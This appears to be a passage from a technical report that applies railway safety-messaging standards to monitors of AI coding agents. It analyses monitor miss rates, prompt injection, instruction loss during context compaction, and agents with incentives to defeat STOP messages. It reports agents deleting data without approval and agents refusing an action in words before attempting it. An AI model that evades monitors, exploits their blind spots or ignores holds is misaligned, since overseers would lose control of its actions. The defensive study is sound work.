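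For AI agents, even the count of failures is unreliable. The OpenClaw case became known because the user worked in AI safety and posted about it, and the AI Incident Database added it on 18 June 2026, almost four months after the event. Nobody has published how many agents were working under a similar instruction at the time, or how often compaction removed that instruction. An operator who logs every hold and stop at the enforcement point, along with the agent's next action, could calculate a failure rate for its own system.

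## Intact messages with the wrong content

In semantic corruption, the bits of a monitor message arrive unchanged, but the content is wrong or the receiver misinterprets it. Unlike the corruption in the railway catalogue, semantic corruption produces no mismatch that a check value could detect. On the Cambrian line, for example, the error began with the sender, and movement authorities went out without speed restrictions.

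A PERMIT that deletes the only copy of last year's release can have its authenticity, integrity, timeliness and sequence all intact.

CENELEC's January 2025 draft defines user data, the content of a message, as data that represents the states or events of a user process. None of the defences tests whether this representation is correct. Evidence that it is correct belongs in the sender's safety case. For monitor-2, the safety case would have to show how often a language model returns PERMIT when it should return HOLD or STOP.

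### How a verdict goes wrong

The simplest case is a misjudgement. Monitor-2 has a listing of "old-builds" and a note that no other copy of the release exists, but it still returns PERMIT.

A correct verdict can also become wrong before gate-7 acts on it. Suppose monitor-2 permits the deletion because a backup exists, and a second later a scheduled job removes that backup. The command hasn't changed, so the fingerprint matches, and the PERMIT is still within gate-7's two-second limit.

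The verdict may also belong to a different action. Monitor-2 may judge several calls in parallel, and a bug may attach the PERMIT for a harmless test run to the fingerprint of the deletion. The check value is then computed from the mismatched pair, so it can't reveal the error.

A language model can make a similar mistake without a bug, by treating consent to one action as consent to another. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the mistaken approvals the company examined, this model identified the danger but concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite existing history.

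Warnings are often ambiguous. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor with the verdicts ALLOW, WARN, BLOCK and REVIEW, where an action may run after either ALLOW or WARN. If the developers of monitor-2 added a WARN that meant "a person should look first", and gate-7 treated it as "release and log", dangerous calls would run despite a correct warning.

Numbers cause trouble when the sender and receiver use different scales or thresholds. If 0.9 means "probably safe" to the monitor's developers and "probably dangerous" to gate-7's, the verdicts are reversed, and somebody would quickly notice. A mismatched threshold is harder to spot. Suppose gate-7 holds every call with a risk score above 0.5, and a new version of the model gives the same dangerous calls 0.45 instead of 0.6. Gate-7 now lets those calls run, although the field's name, type and range haven't changed.

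The receiver's error rate also depends on which output it uses. On Yang's own 300 scenarios, AgentTrust gave the expected verdict in 95.0 per cent of cases but the expected risk level in only 73.7 per cent. An enforcement point that applied its own threshold to the risk level instead of using the verdict could therefore make many more mistakes.

### When the command lacks the answer

Some commands don't contain enough information to judge whether they are acceptable. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is acceptable if nothing is blocking the machine's light curtain, a safety sensor made of light beams, and unacceptable otherwise.

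A monitor that sees only the text has the same input in both cases. If it always gives the same answer, it is wrong in one of them. If it answers "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe case and 1 − q in the unsafe one, so on average it gets one of the two right, whatever q is.

Taukoor and colleagues tested this with 15 commands for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They paired each command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and gave a model credit for a pair only if it got both right. Four language models first received the command alone, then the safety rules as well, and finally the machine's state.

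| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three successes without the state were luck, because the two prompts in each pair were identical. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe, Mistral Small, given the command alone, was right in 33 by denying everything, while Mistral 7B was right in 17 by allowing everything.

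Even with the state, Llama 3.1 8B denied 94 per cent of the cases. When Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in each pair, the other three models reversed both answers in 14, 11 and 4 pairs, so they were responding to the values and not just to a longer prompt.

The test is small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and the state was always complete and current, which it often isn't in practice. All four models are also modest in size, so the scores are weak evidence about newer models. But the argument about identical inputs applies to any model, so a more capable one can't make up for the missing state.

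Coding agents have the same problem. The command "git reset --hard" destroys uncommitted work if the repository has any and is harmless otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the model behind auto mode now receives the repository's current status before it judges such a command.

### Judging the action and its evidence

A monitor can also describe a situation correctly and still approve the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. For example, a model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor, then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow measurement or exceeds the model's authority.

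ADMITBench turns each recommendation into a record that includes the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence with its sources, and the authority under which the model is acting. Fixed checks then compare the record with a description of the plant, in five stages:

1. The record is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant description.
2. The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
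3. The record addresses the relevant hazard or passes the decision to someone else.
4. The action follows the procedures and stays within the model's authority.
5. A simulation or rule predicts no unacceptable physical consequences within a set period.

A record that fails any stage is ineligible and gets no overall score, so a good explanation can't make up for stale evidence. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper answers when the evidence is poor. One test case requires the model to escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

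Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model, and the release covers only two plants, a reactor and a distillation column. Its verdicts are also only as good as the plant descriptions, which people have to write and review. For monitor-2, it would mainly serve as a template. If each PERMIT came with a record of its supporting evidence, ordinary code could check at least the first two stages and parts of the fourth.

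### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for monitors in daily use. OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode is Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether the coding agent Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested it mainly on synthetic cases. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, compared 22 commercial models that return a probability for each safety rule, including Jev 1.14. Beno works for a company that sells a policy engine for coding agents.

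*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the test's detailed figures.

| Monitor | Test set | Hazards missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 dangerous and 10,000 ordinary actions from real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
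| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | a dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 testers | 11% | not reported |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | not reported |
| Auto mode, stress test | 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review | synthetic cases of an agent overstepping its task, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
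| Auto-review | synthetic prompt injections (planted instructions) | 0.7% | not reported |
| Jev 1.14 with detailed rules | 1,108 synthetic tool calls | 1.8% of rule violations | 4.8% |

The spread from 0.7 to 81 per cent comes largely from differences between the test sets. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be about 8 to 30 per cent. In the stress test, some harmful actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without checking them with its model. The miss rate was still 70.3 per cent for the 160 actions the model did check. Claude Opus labelled the actions and people checked the labels, but reasonable judges may disagree about what the user had permitted when a task was ambiguous.

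Auto-review's false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent is measured against a weak standard, the decisions of users who had approved the same requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that many users probably do so by reflex.

A monitor can also get credit for blocking the wrong action. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a monitor called TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 86.8 per cent of the tasks in one test set, but blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Another monitor, Caper, blocked the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0 per cent of harmless twin tasks. Trębacz and colleagues also report 96.1 per cent detection for Auto-review on MonitoringBench. This figure counts a sequence as detected if Auto-review would reject any action in it, so it could include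 sequences in which Auto-review would have let the harmful step through.

### Wrong verdicts against undetected errors

Assume that monitor-2 issues 10,000 verdicts a day, that one action in 1,000 is hazardous and that the monitor misses 5 per cent of the hazardous ones:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5 missed hazards per day

One hazardous action therefore passes every two days. For the channel, assume one corrupted message per hour and the OPC UA Safety limit of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the chance that a corrupted message passes the check:

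24 × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸ undetected corrupted messages per day

This is about one every 285,000 years, so wrong permits are about 50 million times as frequent. Even if the channel corrupted all 10,000 messages every day, only about one would pass unnoticed every 685 years. Once a channel has a proper safety code, a longer code makes no practical difference to the total risk.

The monitor's rate, about 0.02 per hour, is roughly 2,000 times the SIL 1 limit for a whole safety function. To stay within that limit with ten hazardous actions a day, the monitor could miss at most one in 42,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, its developers would need about 125,000 representative hazardous cases with no misses, far more than any test set in the table contains.

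The result depends heavily on how often the agent's actions are hazardous. If only one action in 100,000 were hazardous, one hazardous action would get past the monitor every 200 days. Not every missed hazard causes harm, since a backup or a sandbox may limit the damage. The designers can count these protections in the safety case if they can show that the protections work.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, monitor-2 would also block about 40 harmless actions a day, compared with 9.5 hazardous ones, so about four out of five blocks would be mistakes. A person who has to review every block soon learns to expect a false alarm. In the study with 1,053 testers, people stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

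### Clear verdicts, current state and simple rules

A closed set of verdicts, each with one prescribed reaction, prevents ambiguous warnings. Gate-7 should treat any value outside the set as HOLD. The set should also include a verdict for missing information. Taukoor and colleagues let their models answer only "allow" or "deny". When Qwen 2.5 14B was given the rules but not the state, it gave no clear majority verdict in 37 of 50 cases, and the researchers recommend adding an option to defer. When the judging model is unreachable or an internal error occurs, AgentTrust returns REVIEW, which sends the decision to a person or a second policy.

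If the monitor applies the threshold itself, it sends the agent only a verdict, so the two can't disagree about a scale. The monitor's developers still have to recheck the threshold whenever they change the model. They can also make the rules more explicit. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules, the share of rule violations that Jev 1.14 detected rose from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent. With the one-sentence rules, the seven best models judged that 2.6 to 7.3 per cent of hazardous actions violated no rule. With the added examples, the range was 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. These improvements suggest that vague rules had caused many of the errors.

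Binding the verdict to the system's state guards against outdated permits. Besides the fingerprint of the command, the PERMIT could contain a second fingerprint of the facts behind it, such as the list of files in "old-builds" and the identifier of the backup. Gate-7 would recompute the second fingerprint just before starting the command and request a new verdict if it had changed. Because the facts could still change after this check, gate-7 could also lock the directory and the backup until the deletion is complete. The fingerprint should cover only relevant facts, because something is always changing in a busy repository, and it can't cover facts that the monitor never considered.

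A similar binding catches the mix-up between parallel calls. The monitor's software can put a random identifier in the model's input for each call and require the model to repeat it with the verdict. If the identifier in the reply doesn't match the one sent with that call, the software discards the verdict.

Plausibility checks like the trackside ones Heinrich and colleagues proposed are a further safeguard. For example, gate-7 could refuse to delete any directory that has no backup. Anthropic has added a comparable category to auto mode, "hard denies", for actions the monitoring model should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The model still has to recognise these actions, so a rule in ordinary code gives a firmer guarantee.

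### A second monitor

The benefit of a second monitor depends first on how the designers combine the two verdicts. Letting either monitor block an action reduces misses but increases false alarms. Requiring both to agree does the opposite.

Auto mode uses the second arrangement. Its fast first stage missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions that the first has flagged. Adding it reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 per cent. With monitor-2's daily traffic, the second stage would cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 a day and raise missed dangerous actions from 0.7 to 1.7 a day. Anthropic accepted the additional misses because auto mode mainly replaces sessions with no checks.

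In the first arrangement, two monitors that each miss 5 per cent would together miss 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent. One hazard would then pass every 40 days instead of every two. The general formula is:

joint miss rate = miss rate of A × share of A's misses that B also misses

If B also misses half of what A misses, the joint rate is 2.5 per cent and one hazard passes every four days.

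Monitors that receive the same incomplete input tend to miss the same hazards. Beno truncated tool calls at 16 kibibytes. On the 20 actions in this test, detection fell from 100 to 65.2 per cent for each of ten models, because they were all missing the same part of the text. Adding more monitors wouldn't have restored the missing text. An agent that can shape what its monitors see can create such a gap on purpose.

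Shared training can have a similar effect. Two copies of one language model would mostly fail together. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they might all assume that a directory called "old-builds" is disposable. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In Beno's study, GPT-6 wrote the test cases and labels, Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled the cases without seeing the first labels, and the two agreed on 99.9 per cent. This shows that the labels were consistent, but it doesn't rule out errors that both models made.

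Even people and models tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's study, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of all 1,053, so if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116, but they stopped six. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and auto mode.

A second monitor that works differently can still find many hazards that the first one misses. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a trial in which a monitor called Nous, which judges the meaning of actions, ran beside an existing rule-based system for more than 11 days. Among 30,204 calls, Nous flagged 157 hazards that the rules had passed and wrongly flagged four harmless calls. However, the developer of Nous checked only a sample of the 157 and knew Nous's verdicts when checking them. The trial also gives no count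 of the hazards that both systems passed, which matters most for the joint miss rate.

A different monitor can introduce new errors. In *Parallax* (2026), the strictest configuration blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of these false alarms because it judged file operations, emails and web requests, which look quite different from its training data. The system blocked none of the 50 when it skipped the classifier for the affected types of action.

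In the running example, a sensible partner for monitor-2 would be a program that compares a copy of the file system before and after a trial run of the command. It would use different information and a different method. The designers should test both on the same hazardous calls and count how many both miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

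## Intact messages that a language model misreads or forgets

NEN's text defines information as a representation of a process's states or events "in a form understood by the process". The railway committee could take this understanding for granted because the receiver is a fixed program. It reacts the same way whenever the same STOP arrives in the same circumstances, and engineers can test the reaction before the train runs. They can't count on a language model to react the same way each time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can take different sequences of actions from the same starting state, so testers have to define a range of acceptable behaviour instead of one correct result.

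Suppose monitor-2 sends the coding agent a standing hold telling it to leave "old-builds" alone until the release manager has checked it. Once ordinary code has verified the message and inserted it into the agent's context, the hold is only text. The model may mistake its source, give it less priority than the task, or overlook it as the context grows. The software may also remove the hold when it shortens the context.

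### Who sent the message

Under EN 50159, the safety code distinguishes safety messages from ordinary ones on the same network, and designers must show that the defences for safety messages work independently of those for ordinary messages. The receiver can then tell the two kinds apart by calculation, whatever their content.

A language model receives everything as a single stream of text. Software adds role labels to mark the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's requests, the results of tool calls, and the model's own reasoning and answers. The model can't check a MAC by reading it. It would need the secret key in its context, where the key could leak, and it would have to carry out a long calculation without error. Code can check the MAC and add the word "verified", but the same word could also appear in any log file the model reads.

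Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how far models rely on the labels. They put identical passages of web text under five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation that contained reasoning by the model gpt-oss-20b, and found that the style of the text outweighed the label. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85 per cent probability of being the model's own reasoning when the labels were correct, 83 per cent when there were no labels, and 85 per cent when every passage had the user label.

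This confusion helps explain prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that the agent reads. In 1,000 such attempts against agents, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier found the least confusion to 70 per cent where it found the most. That is only a correlation, but when Ye and colleagues changed the style but not the argument of texts that imitated a model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

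A model with this weakness could mistake a sentence in a project file for a release from monitor-2, or it could mistake a genuine hold for a line of tool output. The researchers didn't test monitor messages, so the frequency of either mistake is unknown.

Code can search files and web pages for text that copies the monitor's exact format and remove it, but it can't search for a tone of voice. Training helps against familiar attacks, although Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly recognise known patterns and don't reliably track where text came from. Another approach is to change the architecture so that each piece of text carries a role signal separate from its words. This would come closer to the railway rule if the trained model follows the signal even when the text's style suggests a different source. A classifier like the one Ye and colleagues used could test whether the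 model does this.

### What the message competes with

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user and the user outranks instructions in tool output. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measured how well 32 models do this. When a user's request conflicted with the system message, the models followed the system message in 85.8 per cent of cases on average if the user openly challenged the rule, and in 83.1 per cent if the conflict was only implicit. When tool output conflicted with the user's task, they followed the user in 67.7 or 71.6 per cent of cases on average, depending on how the user had worded the task. Results varied widely between models. GPT 5.4 followed the system message in 99.2 per cent of open challenges, and a Claude Opus model resisted all conflicting tool output.

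In the tool-output tests, compliance means ignoring the instruction in the tool output. This is a problem for monitor messages, because the obvious place for a monitor's explanation is the result of the blocked call. If the user has asked for a clean-up and a tool result contains an order to leave "old-builds" alone, a well-trained model may treat the order as an injection. A model that resists injections better may give less weight to a genuine hold placed there. Designers should therefore put holds in a role that outranks the user and use tool results only for plain facts, such as "the call did not run".

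A model can fail to act correctly on a high-ranking message. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tested models on conflicts between two complete tasks, where the system task should take priority. Before any special training, six models gave the exact answer to the system task in 9.7 per cent (Qwen3.6-27B) to 55.0 per cent (Nemotron3.5-Lightning) of cases. Exact agreement is a strict standard, and leaving a directory alone is probably easier than completing a rival task. The paper's remedy is to train models on such conflicts. This can change the odds of the right action but can't guarantee it, whereas gate-7 applies a fixed rule.

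### What happens as the context grows

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user message. The models generally failed more often when there were more exchanges in between, especially on rules about how to respond. The researchers also checked whether each model's reasoning stated the applicable instructions correctly. Gemma's overall failure rate was fairly low, but as the context grew, its failures on rules about how to respond increasingly began with missing or misstated instructions.

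Eight exchanges are few compared with an agent session of several hundred tool calls, but two longer tests had more favourable results. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave GLM-5.1 a company rule followed by about 5,900 tokens of context (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads), and the model never broke the rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but delete none until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the context reached 100,000 tokens.

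Distance alone therefore doesn't reliably stop a simple prohibition from working, but the evidence is limited. Chen cites a study by Gamage that found prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer, even when the conversation hasn't been shortened. In a review of 262 papers on validating agents, Mirto and colleagues counted only 14 that dealt mainly with changes over time, compared with 105 on behavioural evaluation.

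### When a summary drops the message

Agent software usually compacts its context by having a model summarise the older part, then continues from the summary. Compaction probably removed the user's instruction in the OpenClaw incident. If the summary omits a hold, the loss resembles a deletion, but the sequence numbers show no gap because the loss happens inside the receiver, after the message has passed every check.

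Wang and colleagues continued their inbox sessions after compaction with a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent then deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The prompt to continue might explain part of the increase, but whether the summary had kept the rule made a large difference. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept it and in 28 of the other 75.

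Chen ran nine tasks on seven models, three times each. Each task combined a rule, such as a ban on emailing outside the company, with a later request to break it. No model broke the rule while the full context was available. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of cases on average, from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In the table comparing the two experiments, Chen's figures come from five of the models and include runs in which planted text tried to make the summary omit the rule.

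| Experiment | Violations when the summary kept the rule | Violations when the summary dropped the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2 of 25 sessions (8%) | 28 of 75 sessions (37%) |
| Chen | 0 of 90 cases | 38% of 315 cases |

The similarity between 37 and 38 per cent is partly coincidence, since the tasks and models differed. Still, both experiments suggest that the missing rule was the main cause. Chen found further evidence by removing the rule from a summary by hand. GLM-5.1 then broke the rule in 60 per cent of cases, but in none after it was restored.

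Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't normally return. Averaged over all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

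The cheating the researchers observed had begun before the first compaction, so they did not find that these losses led to it. In their separate tests of task performance, earlier compaction barely affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its work could therefore fail to notice that a hold was lost.

Summaries also tend to lose messages such as holds. Salle and colleagues examined 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8 per cent of the instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files on disk, but a ban on touching a directory may exist only in the context. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety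 norms by only 6, because the models often refuse to break those norms even without a rule.

The rule's position also matters. In a smaller test with three models, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in tool output. A hold in the result of a blocked call is therefore vulnerable first because of its low rank and later because of compaction.

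Designers should test the summarising model as well as the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the company-specific rules in 7 per cent of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it used DeepSeek's. An operator who switched to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make the same agent much less reliable.

### Letting the enforcement point act

The most dependable remedy is for gate-7 to enforce the hold itself and use the text only to inform the model. Gate-7 adds "old-builds" to a list of protected directories and rejects every call that would change that directory, even if the model has misread or forgotten the hold.

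Chen, for example, counted violations with ordinary code that checked details of each proposed tool call, such as whether an email address was outside the company's domain. If the same code had run as an enforcement point, it would have blocked every violation it counted.

This works only for rules that code can evaluate and calls that pass through gate-7. Code can compare a directory name with a list, but "do nothing that might confuse customers" requires judgement, so the monitor would have to examine each call again.

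The text for the model is still useful, because an agent that doesn't understand why a call failed may keep repeating it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that calculated an average profit correctly and then repeated the calculation until it reached its limit of ten turns. Gate-7 could pause the session after three identical rejected calls and notify a person. Forgetting the hold would then waste time, but "old-builds" would remain intact.

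### Repeating standing messages

Railway engineers protect against a lost message by sending the current state at regular intervals. Similarly, after each compaction, the software around an agent can reinsert the holds that are still in force.

When Wang and colleagues restated the inbox rule in the first user message after compaction, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100. They left the summary unchanged, and in at least one session it had turned the user's request for suggestions into a task to delete emails. In such a case, the agent reads the repeated rule alongside a false account of the task. Correcting the summary too would be safer.

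Repeating or emphasising a rule before compaction is less effective. One summariser kept the rule in 9.1 per cent of summaries, and in 22.0 per cent when the rule was called an important constraint. Stating the rule in more user messages also helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 30 repetitions.

Both research teams got better results by storing the rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and record any constraints in a list, which the software added to every summary. The list captured between 90.3 and 95.1 per cent of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54 per cent, barely better than chance, to between 93.4 and 96.3 per cent.

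That system reads only user messages, so it would miss a hold that arrived in tool output. Monitor messages don't need the small model, because gate-7 has their exact text and can supply the holds currently in force, including any changes since the last compaction. If the software copied old messages instead, it might keep repeating a hold that the release manager had lifted.

Chen inserted the exact rule, using about 47 tokens, after each compaction, and none of the seven models then broke it. In another test, three models given the repeated rule still completed 99 per cent of 84 permitted actions, so the repetition didn't make them needlessly cautious.

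A larger run of 270 cases per condition produced no violations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the violation rate still extended up to 1.4 per cent. If the agent had a reason to break a hold once an hour, a rate of 1.4 per cent would mean 0.014 violations per hour, which is 1,400 times the SIL 1 limit.

Repeating a rule also doesn't protect it against forged messages. When Chen added a forged operator update, violations rose from 0 to 17 per cent, even though the rule was still in the context. A label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced violations only to 10 per cent. Chen concludes that the operator's authority needs a trusted channel outside the text. An enforcement point provides one if it accepts changes to its list only in messages with a valid MAC.

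### Asking the model to read the message back

Designers could also ask the agent to repeat the hold in its own words before it continues. A correct read-back confirms reception, as a railway feedback message does, and shows that the model could restate the text. But the model's next tool call is a separate output, and no code in the model forces that call to agree with the read-back.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* examined answers that matched neither task, comparing each model's stated understanding of the tasks, its stated priority and its final answer. In eight of nine models, the largest group of these failures arose at the last step, producing the answer. The exception was Gemma4-12B-it, where 53.9 per cent came from identifying the instructions, 6.2 per cent from choosing between them and 39.9 per cent from producing the answer. A read-back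 that included the priority might have exposed the first two groups, about 60 per cent of Gemma's failures, but not the rest.

Yu and colleagues asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run the agent called the request unethical and illegal, then repeatedly read the patient file and tried to run code that would remove the record. Other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, behaved similarly. The study shows that an agent can clearly refuse an action in words and then attempt it, even without hidden instructions from an attacker. It covered only four tasks and older models, so it can't provide a failure rate for current agents.

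A read-back can also go out of date. If the agent repeats the hold at 14:03 and compaction removes it at 15:10, the earlier answer is no evidence of what is in the model's context at 15:11. The software could ask again after each compaction and compare the answer with gate-7's list, but inserting the current list every time would be simpler.

A read-back is more useful for finding misunderstandings. The software could ask the model whether it may delete a subdirectory of "old-builds" or move the whole directory elsewhere, instead of asking it to repeat the hold. Ordinary code can compare the answers with gate-7's rules, and a wrong answer gives the designers a reason to reword the hold. To measure compliance, the designers should count the calls the agent later proposes that would breach the hold, including those that gate-7 blocks.

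## When the monitored agent has reasons to defeat the message

A language model gains nothing by forgetting a hold. But an agent trained to finish tasks has a reason to defeat a STOP, in the limited sense that its training favours outcomes in which the message fails and the task continues. The agent can have this reason without resenting the monitor or knowing anything about it.

### Faults that depend on the message

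An average error rate describes the danger to STOP messages only if faults ignore what the messages say. The argument that an agent can break this condition has five premises:

1. A residual error rate is an average over all messages. Engineers who apply it to STOP messages assume that faults hit a STOP no more often than any other message.
2. Physical faults mostly behave this way. Thermal noise is as likely to flip a bit in a sign of life as in a STOP.
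3. Developers reward agents for completed tasks. A STOP that works costs the agent this reward, and a STOP that fails does not.
4. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. If some behaviour happens to make STOPs fail, training can strengthen it. A capable agent might also arrive at such behaviour by planning.
5. The agent can influence some part of the process, such as the monitor's inputs, the channel or the code that carries out the verdict.

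If all five premises are true, failures can concentrate on the few messages that matter most while the average failure rate stays low. The strength of the training effect has to be measured and probably varies between models. Designers can most directly make the premise about the agent's influence false, because that influence depends on the design.

NEN's text requires designers to provide a model of the failure modes and to verify and validate every assumption behind their calculations. Measuring losses on a network without an agent can't validate the assumption that faults occur independently of message content once an agent is present.

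### One lost message in a million

In the running example, monitor-2 sends 43,200 signs of life and 10,000 verdicts a day, so it takes about 19 days to send a million messages. Suppose ten of the million are STOPs and the channel loses one message in a million.

lost STOPs per day = messages per day × loss rate × share of lost messages that are STOPs

If the channel is equally likely to lose any message, the last factor equals the share of STOPs in the traffic, 10⁻⁵. If the channel loses only STOPs, the factor equals 1.

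| | Losses ignore content | Losses hit only STOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Messages lost per million | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a given STOP fails | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Average time between lost STOPs | about 5,100 years | about 19 days |

An engineer who watches only the total loss rate can't tell the two columns apart. The type of message lost is much more informative. If the only message lost in 19 days was a STOP, random loss would explain this in just one case in 100,000. Operators should compare the monitor's log with gate-7's and count losses by message type. The comparison can't distinguish an agent's influence from a bug that affects only STOPs, but either needs urgent attention.

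Some defences don't depend on how likely a failure is. For example, a gap in the sequence numbers reveals a missing STOP in either column. Concentration is a bigger problem when the safety argument relies on a measured percentage, such as the monitor's miss rate.

Suppose monitor-2 misses 5 per cent of hazardous actions because it never recognises one particular kind, and catches all the others. Only the missed actions run and earn a reward. If each round of training doubles the frequency of that kind relative to the others, its share of hazardous actions rises to 63 per cent after five rounds and 98 per cent after ten. The monitor has not changed, but its miss rate is almost 20 times as high. These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be much weaker or absent. A miss rate applies only to a particular pair of monitor and agent, so developers should measure it again whenever they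 retrain either. They can also reduce the incentive by giving no reward for sessions in which the logs show that a monitor message failed.

### Which failures help the agent finish

The design of the channel determines which failures let the agent continue.

| Failure | Agent runs until it receives a STOP | Agent runs only with a current PERMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or delay | the task continues | the task waits |
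| Forgery | a false STOP ends the task | a false PERMIT lets the task continue |

A design in which silence means stop has a further advantage against an agent that wants to finish, because a lost message only delays it. The agent still benefits from a forged or replayed PERMIT, but a MAC with a fresh number prevents both. It also benefits from a genuine PERMIT that the monitor should not have issued, which no defence on the channel can detect.

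### Source, participant and receiver

When monitor-2 reads the agent's proposed calls, its explanations and the files it has written, the agent is an authorised source. The standard excludes misuse by authorised sources, so the safety case has to cover misuse by the agent. This exclusion is not a response to AI, since CENELEC's January 2025 draft, *prEN 50159* (2025), kept it from NEN's text of the 2010 edition.

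A MAC on the agent's explanation would prove only that the explanation came from the agent. The fingerprint is more useful because it ties the PERMIT to the call that gate-7 will run. Monitor-2 needs to get the facts behind a verdict from sources that the agent can't write to. A program running under a separate account could list the contents of "old-builds", and the backup server could report whether a copy exists.

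The agent is a participant on the channel when its commands run on a machine or network that also carries the monitor's messages. The defences against outside attackers still work in this case, as long as the agent can't read the cryptographic key. Source identifiers are not enough, and NEN's text requires cryptography if unique identifiers can't be guaranteed because some users are unknown.

An agent may be authorised to send tool calls but not verdicts. Designers should therefore grant authority for each type of message, with separate keys, rather than for a whole machine or account.

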